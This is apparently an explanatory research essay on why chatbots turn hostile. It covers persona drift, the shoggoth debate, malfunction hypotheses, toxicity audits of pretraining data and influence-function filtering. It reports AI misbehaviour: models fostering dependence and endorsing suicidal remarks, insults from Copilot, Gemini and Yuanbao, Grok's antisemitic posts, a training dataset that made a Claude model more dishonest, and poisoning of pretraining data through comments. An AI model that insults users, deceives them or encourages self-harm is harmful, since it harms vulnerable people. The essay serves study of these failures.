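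The Assistant therefore seems to be built largely from helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining, with traits such as being an AI added later. This is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model, because post-training could have produced a character unrelated to anything in the pretraining text. It also implies that the model learned similar but less helpful characters in pretraining.

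### Conversations that lead away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues' most relevant finding for people who ask for help comes from conversations in which nobody asks the model to play a role. They had other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) act as users with invented backstories. For each of four subjects, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and after every turn they measured where the model's activations lay on the axis.

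In conversations about coding and writing, all three models stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they drifted well away from it, whichever model played the user. Answers far from the Assistant tended to follow messages that revealed emotional vulnerability or demanded that the model reflect on its own workings. Practical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept the model close to the Assistant. So someone in distress is more likely than a programmer to be talking to something other than the intended character.

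The models' responses in these conversations were harmful, but they were too agreeable and too attached, which is almost the opposite of ridicule. Qwen told a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage the user to talk to anyone else. Llama claimed a special relationship with another simulated user and, when that user spoke of leaving the world behind, endorsed the idea.

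Lu and colleagues then replayed such conversations while limiting the models' activations. Whenever a model's position on the axis fell below a set level, they moved it back to that level. With the same user messages, the models' replies now suggested contact with other people, and Llama's replies treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. Since only the activations had changed, drift along the axis probably contributed to the original harm. In a larger test using prompts that cast the model as a harmful character, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

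These results fit some reported cases better than others. Colin Fraser asked Copilot about ending his life, the kind of message that moves models away from the Assistant, and Copilot's reply began kindly but turned cruel. Jianghan, however, wanted a bug fixed, and Reddy wanted help with homework. Such requests kept the models in Lu and colleagues' study close to the Assistant, so drift caused by the subject of the conversation is a poor explanation for the two best-known insults.

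Drift also differs from the build-up of insults in the Gopher dialogues. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in position but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and freely gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. If hostility works the same way, a plain practical question might bring a rude assistant back to its usual manner, although nobody in this study tested that.

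Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. But their simulated users may not have behaved like real people in distress, and none of the three models they tested was among the most capable of its time. The researchers also had to leave out models that reason before answering, and those models might drift less.

### A character with most of the details missing

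Some of this looseness may come from how little developers said about the Assistant. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) points out in *the void* that the training text for the first such assistants contained no records of a helpful AI assistant. Developers supplied a short description, along the lines of "helpful, honest and harmless", and some sample dialogues, which is very little information for a model trained to infer what sort of person is speaking. Nostalgebraist thinks most of the Assistant's noticeable qualities are either early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or the model's attempts to fill in what nobody specified.

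Later models have more to draw on, because the web now contains a great deal of text about AI assistants, including some that behaved badly. One commenter on the essay imagined models that learned about Sydney, Bing's hostile chatbot, and began to imitate it whenever they acted as chatbots. A developer could penalise every mention of Sydney, but this might teach the model to hide the resemblance instead of losing it. If something like this happens, each widely reported insult slightly raises the chance of another, because later models learn from the reports how assistants talk.

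Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted in a comment on *the void* that such text matters much. He was discussing stories about dangerous AI, but his argument also applies to rudeness. He imagined only two characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of bad AI might shift their relative weight by "a couple bits" (a factor of about four), but post-training then applies far more pressure in the other direction.

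The arithmetic supports Hubinger as long as the two characters would reply differently to the training examples. If the odds of a contemptuous character start at 1:99, as before, and that character is half as likely as a patient one to write each courteous training reply, then after ten such examples the probability of contempt is about one in 100,000. Quadrupling the starting odds would raise it only to about one in 25,000.

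A character could also be courteous to programmers and scornful of people who sound needy. If every training example is about programming, this character is as likely as the patient one to write each reply, so its odds stay at 1:99 however many examples there are. A fourfold difference in the starting odds would also persist to the end. Another commenter argued against Hubinger that many possible characters behave well throughout training, and that the pretraining text may determine which of them the model ends up with. The more varied the training requests are, the less room this leaves for a hostile Assistant. Large companies train on very varied requests, so the gaps are probably narrow, but the reported insults are rare enough that narrow gaps could account for them.

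nostalgebraist's remedy is for developers to describe the character in full, so that a refusal or a kindness follows from who the character is. Marks and colleagues see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document about how Claude should think and behave, partly as an attempt to give the model a new kind of character to imitate.

### Whether characters explain everything

Even a complete description of the Assistant might not predict everything an AI product does. One view compares the model to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In Marks and colleagues' version, the shoggoth has its own, perhaps alien, goals and plays the Assistant only to further them. An insult might then come from the shoggoth rather than the Assistant. In the opposite view, which resembles janus's, the model is like an operating system that runs characters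 but has no aims of its own.

People who use the same picture can mean quite different things by it. "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real," wrote Colin Fraser, the data scientist from the Copilot exchange, quoted in Willison (2025). But Fraser describes a shoggoth whose only aim is to generate text that is likely to please the people who rate it. Raters would mark down an insult to a civil user, so such an insult would mean that the shoggoth had failed at its aim, and would not reveal hidden malice.

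Marks and colleagues also consider positions between these two, such as one in which post-training creates a simple switch that determines which character the model voices. They imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train this model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Bob whenever the Games come up. The denial would be misleading, though neither character would be lying. Similarly, a model might switch to a scornful character on some cue, and no one could predict this from the polite character's traits.

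The model might instead be writing a story in which a helpful assistant is gradually corrupted, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant would be sincerely kind until the plot corrupted it. This could explain Copilot's reply to Fraser, but only after the fact. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical reply to the post, compares the list of hypotheses to free association. Marks and colleagues themselves call the discussion especially informal.

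They offer some evidence against both extremes. If a shoggoth had its own goals, these should appear when the model is not playing the Assistant. But outside the dialogue format, post-trained models usually just continue documents, as with the notebook file, and show no more sign of consistent goals than base models do.

In another experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected how a post-trained model completed a user's message, which counts against the idea that such a model only predicts text. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the user tossed a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per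 cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each side about an even chance.

This result bears on the claim that fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, amounts to conditioning, meaning that it only revises the probabilities of characters and situations the model could already represent, as in the formula for odds. If this were exactly true, fine-tuning on courteous replies could never eliminate a hostile character that might have written them. The character would keep some probability, and the right context could raise that probability again.

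Marks and colleagues call the claim "somewhat too strong". Besides the coin tosses, they point to a small number of internal features that appear only after post-training. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered recipe for anthrax, with no dialogue format, and it changed the subject every time. Post-training therefore affects some text outside the Assistant's turns. One explanation they suggest is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. If so, a post-trained model might continue a forum page more politely than its base model would, though a refusal to write about anthrax is weak evidence about ordinary rudeness.

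The importance of characters may also change as companies do more post-training. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training could teach models goals that do not belong to any character. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

Some replies do not resemble any character. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said the sum was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. They suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute with screenshots, because a coherent insult can count as a trait of the Assistant and an incoherent one as a failed attempt to portray it.

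## The view that hostile replies are malfunctions with other causes

The simulator view and the persona selection model both start from the words of a hostile reply. A sceptic can object that these words reveal little about their cause, because a software fault, a badly chosen instruction or poor training examples could have produced the same reply.

### The case for doubt

Hostile replies are rare enough that accidents could explain them. According to The Star, there were no reports of Yuanbao insulting anyone before January 2026, despite its tens of millions of daily users.

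The companies hold most of the evidence that could identify the cause. Jianghan's original post was gone by the following Monday. The screenshots that kept circulating show what Yuanbao wrote, but not its hidden instructions, its sampling settings or which version of the model was running. Companies search their own records; OpenAI, for example, uses AI models to check millions of conversations for misbehaviour, and reports that those in which the mood deteriorates are about twice as likely to include a breach of its rules for models. Outsiders can't search these records for insults.

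Even full access to a model may not be enough to explain a strange reply. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour that a single message could trigger in six models whose parameters are public. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The researchers had the exact prompt and could rerun it as often as they liked, but they still had no good explanation. A screenshot of Yuanbao's "get lost" provides less evidence than that, so nobody can confidently trace the reply to a forum from the screenshot alone.

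This is a good reason to doubt any confident account of a single case, but it applies equally to the causes the sceptic proposes, which also need evidence.

### An error in generation or serving

Tencent blamed a low-probability error in generating the text. The program that samples tokens might have picked a very unlikely one, or the serving system, which runs the model for users, might have garbled the input or sent a reply to the wrong person. In either case the model would be working properly, and the same input should get a normal reply once the fault has passed.

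Such faults should often produce nonsense or answers that don't fit the request, but Yuanbao's replies did fit. When a user wanted code fixed, one reply was "Can't you debug it yourself?" *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes failures that look much more mechanical. Given short strings of characters from mixed scripts, models often identified the prompt as unreadable and named the right response, such as asking for clarification, but kept writing. Some kept repeating that they were confused or invented a task, and others repeated one string until they reached the length limit. Although these prompts were meaningless, unlike Jianghan's, one would expect a malfunctioning system to produce output like this rather than a short, fluent insult.

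A defender of Tencent's account can answer that only the first word has to be an error. If the sampler picks "stupid" by accident, the model continues from that word, and the rest of the reply can be both fluent and abusive.

The timing is harder to explain, because Jianghan reported two insults within two hours. Suppose each reply had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of being an insult. Someone who received 20 replies would have about one chance in 500 billion of getting two insults. With ten million such users a day, a case like his would occur about once in 140 years. A fault that lasted for hours would explain both insults, but it should have affected many people, and most outlets traced the story to Jianghan alone. Something about his conversations probably made insults more likely.

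### Frustration after repeated revisions

He may have kept asking for changes, as the lawyer in Xi'an did. People lose patience when that happens, and a model that learned from human writing might imitate a worker who does. The reply would then be an imitation of frustration, not mockery. "Get lost" fits frustration better, because a frustrated worker wants the exchange to end, whereas someone who ridicules a request is usually enjoying it or performing for others.

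If this is the cause, hostility should increase with the number of rejected attempts and be almost absent from first replies. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) ran a similar test on nine models in *Gemma Needs Help*. They set tasks that included number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer with messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. The average for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth, and over 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations were rated highly negative (5 or more). Gemini models also showed raised frustration. For the other models, including Claude, GPT and Grok, the highly negative share was below 1 per cent.

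But most of this frustration was self-blame. Gemma apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance". Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer to hostility when it said it would stop responding to messages that said "Wrong" or "Incorrect". In a further test, where another model tried to provoke emotions by any means, Gemma scored higher than the other open models for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. Some models therefore express distress after repeated rejection, but they are more likely to criticise themselves than to turn hostile. Soligo and colleagues did not test Yuanbao, which might react differently.

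*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports a change in behaviour as well as tone. In one setting, a model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral turns. The effect did not carry over to an arithmetic task, and more misbehaviour does not necessarily mean more insults.

### Matching the user's tone

A model may also pick up the user's manner. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages and found that the models adapted their wording to the users more than the users adapted to them. If this extends to rudeness, hostile replies should follow hostile messages, and a politer version of the same message should get a polite answer.

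Users give chatbots plenty of rudeness to match. A company called Searchable analysed millions of anonymised messages sent between September 2025 and September 2026 and found that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. According to the Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), just over half of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding.

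The share of messages that contain mistreatment is much smaller than the share of users who mistreat the assistant. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 1.5 million user messages from 2023, collected on websites where people try out and compare chatbots. They estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9 per cent of the messages, including by insulting it and by trying to force it to break its rules. Attempts to force rule-breaking were concentrated in the first message, whereas insults and threats built up over a session.

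It is less clear that models return the abuse. Researchers at Lancaster University found that ChatGPT could mirror sustained hostility and escalate to insults and explicit threats, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026), another AI-generated summary. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that companion chatbots "play along" with about 45 per cent of harassing messages, and counts retaliation separately.

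In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 48 conversations each. In every conversation, a simulated user with a harmless task moved from frustration to sustained personal abuse over five turns. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation for good in half of its runs. Claude Fable 5 usually stepped back but always offered further help, and Grok 4.5 kept working on the task in 44 of 48 runs. These responses are calm, but the study recorded only whether a model withdrew, stayed available, kept working or objected to the user's tone, so it had no separate category for an insult in return.

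Matching the user can't explain an insult to someone who was civil, as Jianghan was by Tencent's own account. It could have contributed to the reply the lawyer received, since he had complained about the design.

### An instruction to match the thread

A model can also match the tone of people other than the user if its instructions tell it to. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

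xAI published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on 7 July had mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI says it ran experiments to find the lines responsible and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. The third told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response". According to xAI, this last instruction made Grok give priority to earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly.

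The added instructions are the best-documented of the rival causes, because xAI named the exact lines and tested them. If they caused the hostile replies, those replies should appear when the instructions are added, cluster in threads that are already hostile, and stop when the instructions are removed. The dates fit, but xAI also paused Grok's replies and rebuilt parts of the system, so the recovery doesn't show that the instructions alone were responsible. Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which fits the instruction about giving offence better than the one about tone. xAI did not publish the results of its experiments. The posts also mostly attacked groups of people, not users asking for help.

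The case also partly supports the simulator view, because Grok was actually writing in a web thread and its instructions were to do roughly what a base model does by default.

### Confusion about who is speaking

A model trained on many conversations in which users abuse chatbots has learned that an annoyed message often follows a failed answer. If it lost track of whose turn it was, it might write the user's insult in the assistant's place.

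Models do make mistakes of this general kind. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that they identify a speaker more by the style of the text than by its label. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one training method sometimes made a model answer as a character in the user's story instead of as an assistant, and that a further round of training substantially reduced this. If a user described a cruel manager, a model making this mistake might reply as the manager.

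Neither study tested whether assistants repeat users' abuse, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, the insults should be ones that users would direct at a chatbot, such as complaints about useless answers and repeated mistakes. The reported cases don't fit this well. Gemini addressed Vidhay Reddy as "human", which users have no reason to call a chatbot, and Yuanbao complained about a stupid request, although users make the requests.

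### Side effects of post-training data

Post-training examples can also change a model in unintended ways. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset about business skills had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for similar datasets, each with about 150 requests and answers, that seemed ordinary but made a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show a chosen behaviour more often.

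The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including more than 500 that made the model more likely to threaten users. Most of the datasets (72 per cent) had the intended effect on all five other models the researchers tried. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of them and guessed their effects, they were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

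A company could therefore make its assistant more hostile without noticing anything wrong in the data. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for harmful datasets. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. If a dataset like this is the cause, insults should begin with a new version of the model and become rarer when the developer drops the dataset, even though the pretraining text stays the same. Marks and colleagues would probably say that such a dataset changes the Assistant's character, in which case this explanation overlaps with theirs.

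### Triggers and sources

Supporters of the other two views can reply that most of these causes explain what triggers an insult, but not where the model learned it. An accidental "stupid" leads to more abuse only because the model has learned what tends to follow that word. An instruction to reflect a hateful thread would have little effect on a model that couldn't write hatefully. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concluded that both Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part.

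Soligo and colleagues provide some evidence for this distinction, though they studied distress, not ridicule. They gave the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the same partly written replies to continue. The base models expressed broadly similar levels of distress, which post-training increased in Gemma and reduced in the other two. When the opening was neutral, 6 per cent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2 per cent for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The models could already express distress after pretraining, but post-training strongly affected how often they did.

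The reply is weaker than it looks, however, because models learn nearly all their language in pretraining, so every insult and every apology has a source there in some sense. Tracing insults to pretraining is informative only if a model trained without a particular kind of text, such as mocking threads, would produce fewer insults in response to the same triggers. A company that only wants to fix its product may not need to know the source, provided it has found all the triggers.

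The easiest way to test whether a hostile reply was a malfunction is to rerun the exact input, including any hidden instructions. When Chowdhury and colleagues did this for the behaviours in their catalogue, some appeared in 1 per cent of replies and others appeared consistently. About 300 reruns give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a reply that occurs 1 per cent of the time, but a reply that occurs once in ten million times would need about 30 million reruns. Reruns also can't show whether the model was continuing a kind of page or playing a character. Testing that requires changing the format or the training text.

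| Test | If the model is continuing a page | If a different character is speaking | If the cause is a malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the exact input many times | The insult recurs at a steady rate | The insult recurs at a steady rate | It stops if the fault was temporary, but recurs if an instruction or a post-training dataset caused it |
| Put the same request under the heading of a hostile forum | Insults become much more common | Little change, if the same character keeps speaking | Little change, unless an instruction tells the model to match the thread |
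| Remove the suspected instruction, setting or dataset | Insults continue | Insults continue, unless the dataset shaped the character | Insults stop or become rarer |
| Retrain without threads that mock requests | Insults become much rarer | A smaller fall, since contemptuous characters also appear in fiction and elsewhere | The fault is as common as before, though its output may be less abusive |

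## How much abuse the training text contains, and whether it causes hostile output

The worked example of the mixture formula used an invented figure, 2 per cent, for the share of threads that ridicule a sincere request. Several audits of web text since 2020 have counted toxic or hateful documents of many kinds, including pornography and racist essays, but none measured how people answer requests for help.

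### What the audits found

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of that text. Each contains about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers scored the pages with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. At a threshold of 0.5, 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText and 4.3 per cent of GPT-2's training text were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. These figures cover the linked pages, many of them news articles, but not the Reddit threads discussing them.

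Most later corpora draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), its operators deliberately leave hate speech in so that researchers can study it. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. The detectors flagged similar shares, between 4 and 6.4 per cent, but often disagreed about which pages were hateful. The highest share came from the detector that flagged pages with at least three terms from a list of hateful words. Requiring only one term raised that share to 17.8 per cent, and requiring ten lowered it to 1.2 per cent.

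Recent audits use language models to classify pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. It counted pages as toxic if they promoted something harmful, but not if they merely discussed it. Between 2.1 and 4.1 per cent of pages were toxic, but most of these were about sex, crime or self-harm. Hate and violence, the category that includes targeted harassment, accounted for only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of all pages.

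In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist and hateful text in 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus used to train the OLMo models. Language models flagged candidates, and Mattheis, an expert on extremism, read 30 of them. Sixteen contained extremist narratives or hate speech. From this, the researchers estimate that at least one document in 2,000 contains such material.

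A few of the 30 texts were conversations between several people, with nothing to show where one post ended and the next began. In a mocking thread in this form, the request and the insult would run together as continuous text. A model trained on it could still learn that insults follow requests, but it would have less evidence that a different person wrote the insults.

The sample also included five documents from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for mocking and harassing individuals. At that rate, the whole corpus of roughly 5 billion documents would include about 125,000 from the forum, though with only five in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40,000 to 290,000. Most of the forum's targets never asked it for help, so even this text is only loosely related to ridicule of a sincere request.

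Two other measurements show how much the result depends on what researchers count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). In a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, a later version of the corpus, documents graded 3 or above contained 5.5 per cent of the tokens. The BabyLM corpus is a collection of up to 100 million words meant to suit a child, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that 3.39 per cent of its sentences were toxic or hateful. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that models trained on the corpus could produce hate speech. The organisers have since released a detoxified version.

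| Audit | Corpus | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | OpenWebText | Documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2's corpus | Documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 | 4.3% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | Pages that a hate-speech detector flagged | 4.0%, 5.2% or 6.4%, depending on the detector |
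| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb | Pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic in any category | 4.1%, 2.1% and 3.9% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb | Pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic for hate or violence | 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.3% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma | Extremist or hateful documents, adjusted after an expert check | At least 0.05% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Dolma 3 sample | Tokens in documents graded 3 or above for harm | 5.5% |
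| *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* | BabyLM | Toxic or hateful sentences | 3.4% |

People usually ridicule a request in a reply, so the number of replies that reach the training text also matters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 Common Crawl pages. They replaced real comments with test comments and processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3. About 72 per cent of the test comments survived conversion to plain text, but only 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent for real comments.

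By these figures, about 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl pages would carry a test comment into the training text. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The researchers searched for traces of known comment platforms, so they probably missed many forums, where people often ask for help.

### Why toxicity classifiers miss ridicule

A reply can be contemptuous even when every word in it is polite. Someone who asks why a program won't start might be told, "Have you considered reading the error message? It's in English." Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective relies too heavily on swear words, slurs and similar cues, and can miss subtler hostility.

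The same reliance produces false alarms. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) applied a classifier trained on modern web text to historical books and newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". In one newspaper collection, the word "bitch" was common but always referred to an animal. A filter based on a list of bad words would remove those pages but keep the remark about the error message.

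Sarcasm is even harder to detect, because it can use the same words as a sincere compliment. "Great question" is friendly after a thoughtful question and insulting after one that the writer has just called obvious. A classifier needs the rest of the thread to tell these apart. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset for judging comments in context, allows a rough comparison of models and people at this task. GPT-4o labelled 30 to 40 per cent of comments as potentially toxic, and human annotators labelled nearly 50 per cent. Their samples were selected differently, which may explain part of the gap.

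A page that mocks a quoted request can be hard to judge because nearly all of its text may be harmless. It may copy four civil paragraphs and add only "Look at this guy". Judging the page requires knowing why the writer quoted the request. GPT-4o had trouble with a similar judgement in the audit by Mendu and colleagues, where it confused pages that only reported hateful statements with hateful pages. It found 61 per cent of the pages that experts had labelled toxic for hate or violence. Perspective found 51 per cent of toxic pages across all categories, some of which it was not designed to detect.

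The classifiers miss some ridicule and flag some text that contains none, so the audits do not give even an upper limit on the amount of ridicule. To measure it directly, researchers could take a random sample of threads that open with a request for help and have people read each request together with its replies. They could then replace the invented figure in the worked example with the share of threads that contain a ridiculing reply.

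### How harmless openings led to toxic text

Audits of training text can show what a model might have learned, so Gehman and colleagues tested what models write. They divided Perspective's toxicity scale into four equal ranges and took 25,000 OpenWebText sentences from each. They cut every sentence in half and had each of five models write 25 continuations of the first half, using nucleus sampling with a total probability of 90 per cent. Each continuation was up to 20 tokens long. They then counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

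This happened 82 to 90 per cent of the time when the opening was toxic, and still 44 to 60 per cent of the time when it was harmless. GPT-3's figure for harmless openings was 50 per cent. All the models tested were base models.

GPT-3 could produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries half the time even if far fewer than half of its continuations were toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a 2.7 per cent chance of toxicity in each continuation would be enough. Some openings are riskier than others, so the true average is probably higher than 2.7 per cent.

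The harmless openings were also unusually likely to lead to toxic text. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the roughly 99,000 openings were, so more than a third of the harmless openings must have come from toxic sentences. The harmless openings that led all five models to write highly toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of". A quotation mark suggests that someone is about to speak, and speech may be less polite than the author's own prose. Ordinary requests for help would probably lead to toxic text less often.

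One of the five models, CTRL, takes a label for the kind of text it should write. The Wikipedia label clearly reduced toxicity when the model had no opening to continue. When the model was given harmless openings, the label only reduced the share that led to toxic text from 50 to 44 per cent. This partly supports the simulator view, since the kind of page mattered, but the first few words of a sentence could largely outweigh the label's effect.

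*GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. In the human-written sentences, a more toxic first half tended slightly to go with a less toxic second half. This comparison exaggerates how much more models stick to a hostile tone than people do, because Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences by their overall toxicity. A highly toxic sentence with a mild opening therefore had to have a harsh ending, which hides any tendency of human writers to keep to one tone.

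The strongest evidence in *RealToxicityPrompts* that training text affects toxicity is an experiment in which Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. Training on toxic documents raised the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text from 48 to 77 per cent, and training on non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 23 per cent. However, this text was concentrated at the end of training. A small share of abusive text scattered through pretraining may have a different effect, as experiments with added text from the forum 4chan suggest.

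*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes a smaller, controlled experiment. Deleting the toxic sentences before pretraining significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly weakened its performance. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences weakened performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the drop in bias. The experiment measured bias, though, and a less biased model could still be rude to the person asking.

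### Tracing an output to its training text

Experiments like these show the effect of a whole group of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single passage: if the passage had counted slightly more in training, how much more likely would a given output have been? Here x is the training passage, p is a prompt and c is the completion whose source the researcher wants to find:

Influence = −∇log P(c | p)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

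L(x) is the training loss on the passage, which measures how badly the model predicts it. ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how strongly a quantity responds to each model parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters change. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates which way the parameters would move if the passage had more weight in training. The formula multiplies that movement by how sensitive the completion's probability is to each parameter. A positive result means the passage makes the completion more likely.

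The calculation is impractical in this form because, for a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and columns. Researchers approximate it by treating the model's layers as independent, and have applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to use influence functions to find the training text behind toxic output. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. They took toxic completions from *RealToxicityPrompts* because the model's own were too rare and too similar to one another. They averaged the gradients for many of these completions, scored every training document and removed the highest-scoring ones. Then they retrained the model from scratch.

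Removing up to a tenth of the training documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half lowered it by 33 per cent but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Filtering with a plain toxicity classifier worked better, cutting the share of prompts that led to toxic text by 46 per cent, from 56 to 30 per cent, with little loss of quality.

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Documents with high scores often contained many common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", which make almost any sentence more likely, toxic or not. Each document also received only one score, even though it might contain thousands of harmless tokens around one abusive remark.

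They therefore made three main changes:

- They subtracted each passage's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, so that text useful for both no longer received a high score.
- They scored individual tokens. They then selected high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, starting with the documents that had the most and the strongest of them, up to 2 per cent of the corpus.
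- They kept the selected tokens in the corpus but reversed their effect on training, so that the model learned to make them less likely instead of more likely.

The results below are for Pythia-1B, a larger version of the model. Each figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. RAD uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic words as it generates text. The figures in the last column come from a different classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping.

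| Method | All prompts | Harmless prompts | All prompts, implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 33.5% | 56.3% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 26.0% | 45.5% |
| Removing documents with a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 20.1% | 41.0% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 17.4% | 40.6% |
| RAD | 13.8% | 2.2% | 27.8% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 2.9% | 23.0% |

IF-Guide cut toxicity by a factor of nine on the usual measure, but by a factor of only 2.4 on a measure of implicit toxicity. The second figure is probably the better guide to condescension, though neither classifier measures it directly. The usual measure may also overstate the improvement, because the same classifier had selected the toxic completions used to guide the method. The model also lost some general ability, with its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage falling from 50.9 to 46.4 per cent. When applied to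 models that had already been pretrained, IF-Guide still reduced toxicity substantially, and the loss of ability was negligible.

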